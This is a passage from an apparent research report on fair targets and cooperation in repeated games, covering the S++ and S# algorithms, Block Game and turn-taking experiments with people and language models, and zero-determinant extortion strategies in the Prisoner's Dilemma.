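| Row insists | 1.00, 0.33 | 0, 0 |

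A player who yields gets at least 0.33, and a player whose partner always insists can't get more than that, so both players' minimax values are 0.33. There are ten schedules of one or two joint actions. Three leave a player below 0.33, and the other seven are the five listed below plus the mirror images of the second and the last.

| Schedule | Payoffs | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.51, 0.51 |
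| Both yield, then only Row insists | 0.92, 0.585 | 0.59, 0.255 |
| Row and Column insist in turn | 0.665, 0.665 | 0.335, 0.335 |
| Both yield, then both insist | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Only Row insists | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.67, 0 |

The first schedule is the fair target under the egalitarian, Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and largest-sum rules. Equal turns is the only rule in this report that gives a different target, the third schedule, which is worse for both players. The last schedule is as one-sided as an enforceable target can be.

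S++ turns these targets into leader and follower strategies. Both play their part in the schedule, but only leaders punish deviations, while followers are meant for partners who are themselves leading. S++ creates leaders only for targets that a partner can learn to follow while remembering just the last joint action. It also has a defensive strategy and one that learns a best reply to the partner's past play.

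Each leader decides how long to punish by keeping a running total of what the partner has gained by deviating. When the partner first deviates, the total starts at the partner's payoff in that round, minus the partner's average payoff in the target, plus 0.1. The leader then plays its attack strategy until the total reaches zero, adding the partner's payoff and subtracting the target payoff after every round.

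Suppose Row leads with "both yield" and Column insists once. Column gets 1.00 instead of 0.84, and the count is now 0.26. Row then insists. Column's best reply is to yield and get 0.33, which lowers the count by 0.51 and ends the punishment after one round. Column has earned 1.33 over the two rounds but would have earned 1.68 by complying. Row loses nothing by punishing a partner who reacts sensibly, since Row gets 1.00 in that round.

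The one-sided target needs no separate punishment, because Row insists anyway and Column can only choose between 0.33 and 0 per round. But Column loses little by refusing. In a 50-round game, accepting the one-sided target earns Column 16.5 points. If Column insists too, both get nothing until Row switches to the fair target. Column still earns more than 16.5 points if Row switches within the first 30 rounds. So although the one-sided target is an equilibrium in theory, a stubborn partner who guesses that Row will eventually switch has a good reason to refuse it.

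### What short schedules leave out

Limiting schedules to two joint actions makes the targets easy to recognise, but it can also make different fairness rules produce the same schedule. In the A/B game from the second section, the only schedules allowed are always A, always B, and strict alternation. Ideally, A would be played in 28% of rounds under the egalitarian rule and 63% under the Nash rule. Alternation is the closest option to both, so an agent limited to these schedules would take equal turns under either rule.

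Computing several targets also protects against mistakes about the partner's payoffs. Crandall compared S++ with two leaders that commit to a single target, both based on work by Littman and Stone. Bully picks the target with the highest payoff for itself, and Godfather picks the one with the largest product of advantages. In Chicken, Bully would always insist and Godfather would yield as long as its partner does. In a tournament of 50 random games with three actions per player, Godfather had one of the two highest average payoffs over the first 100 rounds, and S++ was not significantly behind. Crandall then added random errors to each program's information about the other's payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bully and Godfather did much worse, but S++ did only slightly worse because it can try other targets when one is wrong.

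The version that later played with people carries fewer targets. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, describe how it finds them. It solves for the best joint plan under several different weights on the two players' payoffs, much as FolkEgal does, and adds schedules that alternate between two of these plans. From this pool it picks five:

- the one most like the egalitarian solution,
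- the best one for each player that still gives the other the minimax value,
- two more that spread the five as widely as possible.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0, the fair target is (3, 3). The best short schedule for Row alternates between mutual cooperation and Row defecting alone, which gives an average of (4, 1.5). Each of the five targets has two versions, one with a punishment phase and one without.

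### People against S++ in 2014

Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, recruited 58 people at a university, almost all graduate students or postdocs. Each played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, a variant of rock-paper-scissors named after Lloyd Shapley, and an irregular three-action game that the researchers called Chaos. They had a different partner in each game: another person, S++, an older learning program, or a program similar to tit-for-tat. Players didn't know which partner they had. Each game lasted between 50 and 57 rounds, so that players couldn't anticipate the last one, and participants earned between $5 and $15 depending on their points.

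S++ earned about as much overall against people as people did against each other, and the older program earned less. Pairs of people often failed to find a compromise that would have helped both, so this was not a difficult standard to meet. In all four games, S++ did better against a copy of itself than people did against S++.

Despite this success, S++ was sometimes slow. In Chicken, two copies of S++ spent the early rounds trying to bully each other, and some pairs reached the fair target only after round 50. S++ starts with a high payoff threshold, considers only strategies that could meet it, and lowers it when payoffs fall short. In Chicken, the one-sided target yields 1.00 and the fair one only 0.84, so S++ tries the one-sided target first. Bullying is a poor gamble when both sides try it, because a clash gives each player 0.84 less than the fair target, while a round of successful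 bullying gives the bully only 0.16 more. It takes more than five successful rounds to make up for one clash.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S++ clearly outperformed people in self-play from the start. The list of targets probably explains the difference. All four leaders Crandall's method generates for this game give both players the same payoff, and the best of them is mutual cooperation at 0.60. The one-sided schedules, with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.3, have no leaders because a partner with a one-round memory wouldn't learn to follow them. Whether an agent that always starts with its most promising threat starts fairly depends on which targets it can enforce in that game.

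### Adding messages

By 2018, Crandall and colleagues had compared 25 algorithms in play with one another on 144 types of game with two actions per player, and S++ had the best overall ranking. Of the fixed leaders from the earlier tournament, Bully, which insists on a one-sided target, came third, while Godfather, which offers the Nash bargaining solution, came sixteenth. Bully did better because many of the other programs learn a best reply, so they learn to give way to a partner that never does.

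People cooperated less readily. In a first study of four games, a person and S++ played the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. The researchers then built S#, which can state its plans, threats and reactions in phrases from a fixed list and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. Without messages, S# is identical to S++.

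Three studies of S# involved 220 participants and 472 games. In the last one, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game with each other and with S#, through a screen that hid the partner's identity. Mutual cooperation was infrequent without messages, both between two people and between a person and S#, and it doubled in both kinds of pair when players could exchange messages. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either kind of pair, and even without messages they did as well as people who could exchange them. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

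In these results, "mutual cooperation" means the share of rounds in which the pair played the Nash bargaining solution. Two people who take turns insisting in Chicken get 0.665 each, twice their minimax value, but their mutual cooperation is zero by this measure. Low cooperation therefore doesn't always mean conflict, since the players may have settled on a different target. The measure is still useful because it correlated strongly with payoffs in the last study (*r* = 0.91).

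Crandall and colleagues also examined why two copies of S# did better than two people. Once a pair had cooperated twice in a row, S# typically kept cooperating, while many people broke off, and almost all of those who did lost by it. A sizable share of participants also broke promises, whereas S# usually carried out the plans it announced. The researchers estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as much as two copies of S# if they had been as loyal and honest as S#. The estimate assumes that the rest of their behaviour would have stayed the same, which is a strong assumption when each player reacts to the other. But it suggests that people often reached a good target and then failed to keep to it, which a better fairness rule wouldn't fix.

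### The Block Game

The difference between finding some equal outcome and finding the best one is clearest in the Block Game. *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015), one of the earlier studies, used this game. Two players share nine blocks, which come in three shapes and three colours and are worth different numbers of points. They take turns picking blocks until each has three. A player scores the total of the three blocks if they all have the same shape, all have the same colour, or differ in both shape and colour. Any other set loses a quarter of its total.

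The three squares are worth 40 points and the three triangles 10. The red blocks are worth 23 and the blue ones 17. A set in which everything differs is always worth 18, and both players can collect such a set in the same round.

| Arrangement | Points in a round | Average for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Both collect sets in which everything differs | 18 and 18 | 18 |
| Red and blue in turn | 23 and 17 | 20 |
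| Squares and triangles in turn | 40 and 10 | 25 |

The first arrangement is equal in every round but wastes 14 points compared with the last. Alternating between squares and triangles is the Nash bargaining solution. It is also the choice if the goal is equality, because no other arrangement gives both players as much.

Threats are easy to make in this game because any two blocks belong to exactly one scoring set, so a player can punish the other by taking the third block. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the 2018 paper, illustrates a round in which player 2 does this, player 1 retaliates, and both lose points. Since each player can always spoil the other's set, both minimax values are small losses of at most 2.25 points. The triangles are worth much more than these values, so "I always get the squares" is also an enforceable target.

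The equal outcome doesn't require the players to trust each other, an attraction that the payoffs don't show. Someone who takes the triangles first gets 10 instead of 18 and has to trust the other player to return the favour, which would bring 40 instead of 18 in the next round. Giving way first beats two safe rounds on average if the chance of getting the favour back is above 8/22, or about 36%. Two strangers who can't speak may not trust each other even that much, or may not be sure that the other has seen the pattern.

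Oudah and colleagues had 12 pairs of people play about 50 rounds, and did the same with 12 pairs made up of a person and a version of S++ for games with several moves per round. The counts below show how many pairs ended up at each outcome. A half means that a pair counted towards two outcomes.

| Pair | Squares and triangles in turn | Red and blue in turn | 18 each | One-sided | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
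| Two people, silent | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Two people, talking | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person and S++, silent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Person and S++, which comments on past moves | 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Person and S++, which also announces plans | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 | 0 |

In the last row, one pair settled on fixed red and blue sets and two on fixed squares and triangles. The fourth and fifth rows are the most informative. Praise and complaints alone helped only a little, but most pairs reached the best arrangement when the program also stated its target and whose turn it was. The messages in these studies therefore work partly by telling people the target. The direction of the results deserves more weight than the exact counts, because each row has 12 pairs and a small robot in front of the participants spoke the program's lines.

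### Separating the target from everything else

We can't tell from these studies how much the target itself contributed, because S# also differed from a human partner in its punishments, loyalty and messages. The studies also provide little evidence about which fairness rule people prefer. In Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Block Game, the two players' positions are nearly interchangeable, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all recommend nearly the same outcome.

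A later series of experiments, reported in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020), came closer to separating the causes. It used a 15-round version of the Block Game, called the Block Dilemma, with real money. Twenty pairs of people played first, ten of them in silence. None of the silent pairs took turns with the squares. Most settled on safer equal outcomes and earned $0.67 per person per round, compared with $1.08 for pairs who could talk. When two silent copies of S# played each other, they often found the efficient turns, sometimes bullied, and almost never chose the safe outcome.

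These habits conflicted when 45 people played with a robot arm controlled by S#. When the robot gave no signals, the pairs cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds, and both players lost money in many rounds. Only 3 of 12 participants managed to take efficient turns for two rounds in a row. With signals of any kind, cooperation more than doubled.

To test whether people had simply disliked playing with a robot, Whiting and colleagues had ten more participants play in silence with a human assistant who secretly picked the blocks that S# chose. The results were much like those with the silent robot. These pairs fought significantly more than the silent human pairs, and the participants earned only about half as much. The drop in cooperation was only marginally significant, which is unsurprising with ten pairs on each side. Since the partner looked human in both cases, the strategy was probably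 the main cause of these differences.

But the strategy includes more than the target. S# rules out the safe outcome at first because its payoff is too low, and it alternates between proposing turns and demanding the squares. The participants could have been reacting to the demands, to the risk of taking turns, or to the switching between the two. An experiment on the target alone would have to change only the payoffs the agent insists on and keep the partner, the punishments and the messages the same.

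The earnings from the robot study give some indirect evidence. When the robot didn't announce its strategy, it earned $0.76 per round and the person earned $0.46. When it did, it earned $1.04 and the person earned $0.76. Talking about strategy raised both players' earnings by about 30 cents but barely changed the gap between them. The robot also proposed that it should always get the squares in 12 of the 22 games in which it could discuss strategy, while people made the corresponding demand in 4. Messages seem to have helped the pairs waste less, but the division of the gains still followed the robot's one-sided targets.

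People's beliefs about their partner also affect how much they cooperate. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or with S++, without messages. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with people. Those who believed they were playing with a program cooperated less, whether or not they were right, and this cancelled the advantage of S++ when participants were correctly told it was a program. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the program like a human, but this made no difference.

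The label also changed what S++ aimed for. It began by expecting 3 points per round, the payoff from mutual cooperation. That expectation fell over the game, and more so with people who knew it was a program, because they defected more. As the expectation drops, S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so it pursued the fair target less often with participants who distrusted it. The target an agent plays in such a study therefore depends partly on how people treat it.

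People may also care less about a fair split if they think nobody receives the machine's share. A review in Perspectives on Psychological Science found that more than 160 studies of cooperation between people and machines differ drastically in what happens to the machine's payoffs and in what participants are told about it. In an accompanying experiment with 1,198 people, participants cared much more about a machine partner's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew a person would receive it. They cared little when they knew nothing about where the payoff went. An agent that asks for an equal share of the points may have a better chance of getting it if its partner knows that a person will receive them.

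## Turn-taking among people and language models

In the Block Game, most pairs found the best arrangement only when they could talk about it. Players who can't announce a plan have to work out a schedule from each other's moves. Alternation is probably the easiest schedule to find. In a symmetric game, it makes the players' payoffs equal after every second round. It needs no coin or calculation, each player only has to remember the last round, and a wrong move is obvious at once. Alternation is a good schedule only where the best outcomes favour one player at a time, which was not the case in the previous section's Chicken game.

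To alternate, players still have to agree on who takes the bad turn first, keep the same count, and respond to mistakes in the same way. Suppose Row and Column alternate in the A/B game, and Column plays B by mistake in an A round. Row moves on and plays B next, while Column tries to make up for the missed round and plays A. Their choices differ again, and will differ in every later round if both simply keep alternating.

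### Who takes the bad turn first

Two players in identical positions who follow the same fixed rule always make the same choice, so neither gives way. Lau and Mui (2003), in *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, study a strategy that uses chance to solve this problem. Both players randomise independently until their choices differ. One player gets the better outcome in that round, and they alternate from then on.

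How long two players take to coordinate depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) uses a game in which each of two players demands either a high or a low payoff, such as 30 or 10. If the demands differ, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability 11/12. Players who expect to alternate lose little by taking the low payoff first, so each demands the high payoff only 57% of the time. Their demands then differ after about two rounds on average, and each can expect 18.4 per round out of a possible 20.

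If the first winner could instead keep the 30 for good, each player would demand it 96% of the time. They would need about 13 rounds on average to settle who gets it, and each could expect only 10 per round. Splitting the gains equally therefore benefits even players who don't care about fairness, because they have less to fight over at the start. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that the loss from unequal splits doesn't disappear when players become very patient.

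With discounting, whoever has the first good turn stays slightly ahead. A fairer order gives each good turn to the player who is behind. For very patient players this produces the Thue-Morse sequence, which begins 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, where each number shows who has the good turn. No finite-state machine can produce this sequence because it never settles into a repeating cycle. Randomising and then alternating takes three states. Kuzmics and colleagues predicted that people would prefer this simpler schedule.

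### How often pairs take turns

They tested this with 62 students at Caltech, who each played ten games with changing partners. In 81% of 298 games, the players alternated without mistakes from the first round in which their demands differed. In 89%, they were alternating at the end. In one session, the players saw the gap between their total payoffs, which was meant to encourage them to give the good turn to whoever was behind, but they still alternated perfectly in 74% of games.

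Groups of three found taking turns much harder. With three different payoffs, a group can rotate in more than one order, and only 6 of the 27 combinations of demands pay anything. When players could see one another's choices after the first success, 30% of the groups kept to a fair rotation from that point and 52% ended with one. When they saw only their own payoffs, the figures were 3% and 5%.

Pairs also alternate less when cheating earns them more. *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) reports an experiment on a game in which two fishermen choose between a good and a bad fishing spot, and split the catch if they choose the same one. Fishermen in Turkey do take turns with such spots. The good and bad spots yield catches of 98 and 42 in one version of the game, and 120 and 20 in the other. In both versions, a player always earns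 more in the current round by going to the good spot. Taking turns gives each player an average of 70 per round, compared with 49 in the first version and 60 in the second if both always go to the good spot.

The experiment involved 192 students in Hong Kong. Each played seven games with different partners, and after every round the game continued with probability 0.9. This probability acts as a discount factor and is high enough to sustain turn-taking in both versions, which require at least 1/7 and 2/3. Among games that lasted more than four rounds, 40% of pairs took turns in the first version and 19% in the second. The median pair that took turns did so from the first round. Only 9 of 664 pairs started taking turns and then stopped.

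*Learning to Alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018) studied Battle of the Sexes with about 20 pairs in each condition, each playing a single game of 40 rounds. In the symmetric version, matching paid 15 to one player and 9 to the other. When both players knew all the payoffs, 40% of pairs alternated and 30% settled on one player's favourite outcome. The alternating pairs began alternating in round 8 on average. When players knew only their own payoffs, 29% of pairs alternated.

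| Experiment | Condition | Pairs that took turns |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzmics and colleagues | Demands of 30 and 10 or 30 and 1 | 81% |
| Cason and colleagues | Catches of 98 and 42 | 40% |
| Cason and colleagues | Catches of 120 and 20 | 19% |
| Arifovic and Ledyard | Symmetric, payoffs known | 40% |
| Arifovic and Ledyard | Symmetric, partner's payoffs hidden | 29% |
| Arifovic and Ledyard | Asymmetric, payoffs known | 40% |
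| Arifovic and Ledyard | Asymmetric, partner's payoffs hidden | 5% |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Kuzmics and colleagues start counting only once the two demands have differed, so their figure leaves out the hardest step. Their players also had ten games to learn in, while Arifovic and Ledyard's had one. Arifovic and Ledyard let players choose any number from 0 to 1 instead of one of two options, which may have made patterns harder to see. Earlier experiments that Cason and colleagues cite found turn-taking in Chicken and in a game where drivers choose routes, so it isn't limited to one type of game.

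### Teaching a partner to alternate

When the catches in the fishing game were 98 and 42, the share of pairs who took turns rose from 18% in the first game to 52% in the last two. When the catches were 120 and 20, it rose from 4% to 24%. Players seem to have passed the habit on. Every pair took turns if both players had done so before, compared with 20% of pairs in the first version and 7% in the second if neither had. Part of this difference may arise because people who like taking turns are more likely to have done it before, but that can't explain why turn-taking became more common over time.

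A player can try to teach a partner to take turns by going to the bad spot in one round and the good spot in the next until the partner joins in. In successful pairs where only one player had experience of turn-taking, that player was the teacher 69% of the time. If the partner insists on the good spot, the teacher loses 7 points per bad turn in the first version and 40 in the second. Successful turn-taking gains 21 points per round in the first version and 10 in the second, so it makes up the loss from one bad turn in less than a round in the first version and in four rounds in the second.

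Standard learning programs rarely learn to alternate. Hanaki (2005), in *Individual and Social Learning*, notes that people seem to see easily that alternation is efficient and fair, while the usual models do not easily reproduce it. Arifovic and Ledyard simulated agents that keep a collection of short plans and favour those that would have earned the most against the partner's past moves. This way of scoring plans, like the regret measure in the section on Littman and Stone's algorithm, ignores how the partner would have responded. Only 5% of simulated pairs learned to alternate in the symmetric game.

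When one agent began with only the alternating plan and the other had no plan, 91% of pairs learned to alternate. When both agents began with the alternating plan, 61% did, because each opened with its own preferred option and they then switched at the same time.

### Equal turns or equal payoffs

In a symmetric game, equal turns also give equal payoffs. In Arifovic and Ledyard's asymmetric game, they give nearly equal payoffs. Row's favourite outcome gives Row 20 and Column 10, and Column's favourite gives Row 9 and Column 17, so alternating between them gives Row an average of 14.5 and Column 13.5. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether people prefer equal turns or equal payoffs.

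Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, made the conflict much sharper. In their Battle of the Sexes, a player gets nothing from the partner's favourite outcome. Column's favourite always pays Column 10, while Row's pays Row 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, depending on the game. Both lose 1 if they fail to coordinate. When Row's favourite pays 20, three schedules stand out:

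| Schedule | Row's favourite outcome | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 1 round in 3 | 6.67, 6.67 |
| Equal turns | 1 round in 2 | 10, 5 |
| Largest sum | Every round | 20, 0 |

When Row's favourite outcome pays Row 50, the players get equal payoffs only if they play it in 1 round out of 6. If they take equal turns, Row averages 25 per round and Column averages 5.

These schedules closely match the fairness rules from earlier sections. The minimax values are just below zero, so the egalitarian solution nearly equalises the payoffs. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give Row's favourite outcome in about half of the rounds, however large Row's prize is, so this experiment can't distinguish them from equal turns.

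The participants were 144 students at the University of Arizona. Each played five games of 67 to 142 rounds with different partners. Half of them started with the symmetric game and moved on to ever more unequal ones, and the other half played the games in the opposite order. Over the 288 unequal games, the pairs settled as follows:

| Final pattern | Inequality rising | Inequality falling | All |
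|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 34% | 12% | 23% |
| Equal payoffs | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Always Row's favourite (largest sum) | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Always Column's favourite | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| None of these | 44% | 53% | 49% |

The most common result was no agreement. The conflict itself probably caused much of this. Well over half of the pairs playing their first game found a fair pattern in the symmetric version, compared with a third or fewer when Row's prize was 50.

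The players' previous games strongly affected whether they chose equal turns or equal total payoffs. Those who started with the symmetric game learned to alternate, and many kept doing so when the payoffs became unequal. Those who started with the most unequal game had more reason to notice the payoffs, and more of them equalised the totals. Both groups then tended to keep their approach, even though equal payoffs required a new schedule in every game.

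Equal turns also became less common as Row's prize grew. Under the Nash rule, the case for equal turns is as strong at 50 as at 20, so people who alternated were probably following a simple convention rather than the Nash rule. The support for maximising the total looks even weaker, since no participant named it as a goal. The Column players who ended up with Row's favourite in every round had also all played as Row in games that settled on Column's favourite or on both players insisting, neither of which maximises the total.

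Players tended to prefer the kind of equality that favoured them. Row players more often signalled equal turns, and Column players equal payoffs. In one game with a prize of 20, Row kept alternating while Column held out for equal payoffs. Column later described the aim as "Try to make everyone earn equal money". Both earned 4.5, less than they would have earned under either an equal-turns or an equal-payoffs schedule.

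### Why 17 rounds in 60 is hard to recognise

In Romero and Zhang's experiment, 52 pairs achieved equal payoffs, even though this can require long cycles, and they usually recovered from occasional mistakes. One pair settled on a cycle of 17 rounds. Most pairs probably tracked both players' total earnings, which the screen showed, instead of counting rounds. Players could then insist on their favourite outcome when behind and give way when ahead. The moves fit this rule in 41 of the 52 games. The rule also corrects mistakes, because the totals always show whose turn is next.

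In the A/B game, the same rule would lead to A in 1 round out of 4, because one A round and three B rounds give each player 14 points. The egalitarian solution has A in 17 of 60 rounds instead, because it equalises the players' advantages over the threat point rather than their total points. Players could reach it by comparing running totals of their advantages, but they would first have to calculate the minimax values, 1.6 and 1.33, and subtract them from their points in every round.

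A partner who sees only the moves would have great difficulty finding this target. If the A rounds are spread as evenly as possible, two or three B rounds separate each A round from the next, and the schedule repeats only after 60 rounds. It has one more A round in every 30 than a schedule with A in every fourth round, and Column might easily mistake that extra round for an error or an attempt to cheat. A schedule with A in 2 of every 7 rounds is even closer to the target, differing by one A round in 420.

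Such precision makes little difference to payoffs. Playing A in 2 of 7 rounds instead of 17 of 60 changes Row's average payoff by 0.014 and Column's by 0.005. Even playing it in 1 of 4 rounds lowers Row's average by only 0.2 and raises Column's by 0.07. An agent that plays with people would probably do better to round its target to a schedule they can recognise. It would lose far more from a partner who failed to follow the schedule than from rounding, since both players lose their whole payoff in any round where they fail to match.

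### Language models in the same games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4 and four other models in ten-round games. In its version of the Battle of the Sexes, when both players choose the same option, the player who favours it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. One partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only five rounds and it earned 50 points. It could have earned 85 by following the program's pattern.

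GPT-4 continued to do this when the researchers changed the payoffs, the labels and the story around the game. But when they asked it to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When they prompted it to make this prediction before each of its own choices, it began to alternate in round 5 and matched its partner in 8 of 10 rounds. In another experiment, with 195 people, participants scored higher in Battle of the Sexes against the version that predicted first, and more of them thought it was human.

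Following a partner who alternates is easier than starting to alternate. Two copies of GPT-4 with the new prompt matched in every round, but always on the first player's favourite, so the first player scored 100 points and the second scored 70. The alternating program never matched a copy of itself, because both copies began by giving way and then switched at the same time.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested a newer model over a longer time. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played for at least 200 rounds, after which each game could end at random. Kang ran every condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200. The copies chose their moves in one of three ways:

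- The plain version picked its next move directly.
- The second version first predicted the partner's next move, as in Akata and colleagues' experiment.
- The planning version inferred which of several described strategies the partner was using, simulated its own options against that strategy over many rounds, and chose the best.

In Battle of the Sexes, all three versions always reached some equilibrium. Kang then described a particular schedule in the prompt, with one outcome in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and told each copy to expect its partner to follow it. In a second game, two firms could take turns running promotions, although in a single round each would want to run one. In some tests the model also had to learn its payoffs from noisy results.

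| Share of rounds on the turn-taking schedule | Plain | Predicts first | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Promotions, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Battle of the Sexes, payoffs unknown | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Promotions, payoffs unknown | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |

The promotion game is easier to interpret. A firm that skips a promotion while its rival runs one loses money in that round and gains only later, so a firm that looks only one move ahead has no reason to skip, even if it predicts its rival perfectly. In Battle of the Sexes, matching the partner's next move is best even in the current round, so a lack of planning can't fully explain the failure. The score of exactly 0% is also odd, because a pair that coordinated on the same outcome every round would match an odd-even schedule about half the time. The copies must have failed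 to coordinate or alternated in the opposite order, unless the score was stricter than Kang's description.

The planning version's success shows that a fairly small model can keep to a schedule for a long time, but the prompt had already specified which schedule to expect. The students in Hong Kong had no such hint, yet about half of the pairs took turns in the last two games with catches of 98 and 42.

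## Equal and unequal splits enforced on people

In the turn-taking experiments, either player could change course at any time, so a pair that failed to agree may have disagreed about the split or just misread each other's moves. To find out how much the split matters, researchers can pair people with a computer program that keeps to one target whatever happens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program can hold its own average payoff in a fixed relation to the person's, so researchers can offer people different splits and compare how they respond.

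### A program that fixes the ratio

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described the strategies that make this possible and called them zero-determinant strategies. In the usual version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each player's minimax value is 1.

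A zero-determinant strategy depends only on the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. With the right probabilities, the long-run average payoffs of the program, *s*₁, and its partner, *s*₂, satisfy a linear equation,

α*s*₁ + β*s*₂ + γ = 0,

no matter how the partner plays. The designer can choose α, β and γ as long as all four probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The name comes from Press and Dyson's proof, in which these probabilities make a determinant equal to zero.

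Extortionate strategies enforce the relation

*s*₁ − 1 = χ(*s*₂ − 1),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. The program's advantage is then χ times its partner's. The following probabilities enforce a factor of 3.

| Last round | Program's chance of cooperating next | Change | Program's advantage minus 3 × person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | −13/13 | −13 |
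| Only the person cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "change" column shows the program's chance of cooperating next minus what it just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The change is always 1/13 of the number in the last column. Over a long game the changes average zero, because the program's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column therefore averages zero too, so the program's advantage is three times the person's, however the person plays.

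The person still determines how much there is to divide. If the person always defects, both players get 1 per round. If the person always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so the program gets 3.73 and the person gets 1.91. No other strategy earns the person more in the long run, so someone who cared only about money would accept this split. The pair (3.73, 1.91) is feasible, enforceable and efficient, and one of Kalai's proportional rules, with a ratio of three to one, would select it as the target.

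Generous strategies apply a similar relation to losses. In the strong version, the program's payoff falls short of 3 by three times as much as the person's does. Both get 3 if the person always cooperates, but if the person always defects, the person gets 2.23 and the program 0.69.

### Sixty people and four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested both types on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs and earned 10 cents per point. The strong programs used a ratio of 3 and the mild ones a ratio of 1.5. The researchers didn't tell the students whether their partner was a person or a program.

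| Program | Students | Program's payoff per round | Student's payoff per round | Program's payoff if the student always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents | 13 cents | 37.3 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents | 17 cents | 33.1 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents | 26 cents | 30 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents | 28 cents | 30 cents |

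The students' payoffs in this table follow from the programs' payoffs and the linear relations. The students' average earnings in the two strong conditions are close to these payoffs.

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played with, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did, because they got a larger share of a much smaller total. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 68% with the generous ones. The gap widened during the game. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with 1 of the 30 playing against generous ones.

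Differences in the monetary incentive can't explain this. At least in the long run, the extortionate programs gave students slightly more to gain than the generous ones did from always cooperating instead of always defecting. The possible gain per round was 9.1 cents versus 7.7 cents with the strong programs, and 15.4 cents versus 14.3 cents with the mild ones.

But the programs differed in more than the split. The generous ones opened with cooperation and sometimes offered it again after mutual defection, while the extortionate ones opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. Hilbe and colleagues found that students cooperated in 81% of rounds after their partner had cooperated and in 22% of the others. A student who cooperated first and then copied the partner's last move, with no thought of fairness, would cooperate in every round with either generous program. With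 the strongly extortionate program, the same student would be stuck in permanent mutual defection after about four rounds on average. Some of the gap may therefore come from a habit of reciprocating, which would lead students to defect more against the extortionate programs.

### When extortion paid

Extortion did better two years later in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), which tested the two strong programs with 256 students in China. The researchers told half of the students that they would play with a fixed computer program, and the others only that they would have a fixed opponent. The games lasted about 60 or 500 rounds. There were eight groups of 32 students, one for each combination of program, instructions and game length. The table shows which program earned more.

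| | Told about the program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generosity |
| 500 rounds | Extortion | Generosity |

In the long games with disclosure, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Half of the extortionate programs earned more than 3, the payoff from constant mutual cooperation. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, strong extortion earned the equivalent of 1.92 points and strong generosity 2.37. The reversal therefore seems to come mostly from people giving in to extortion, although the participants also came from different countries.

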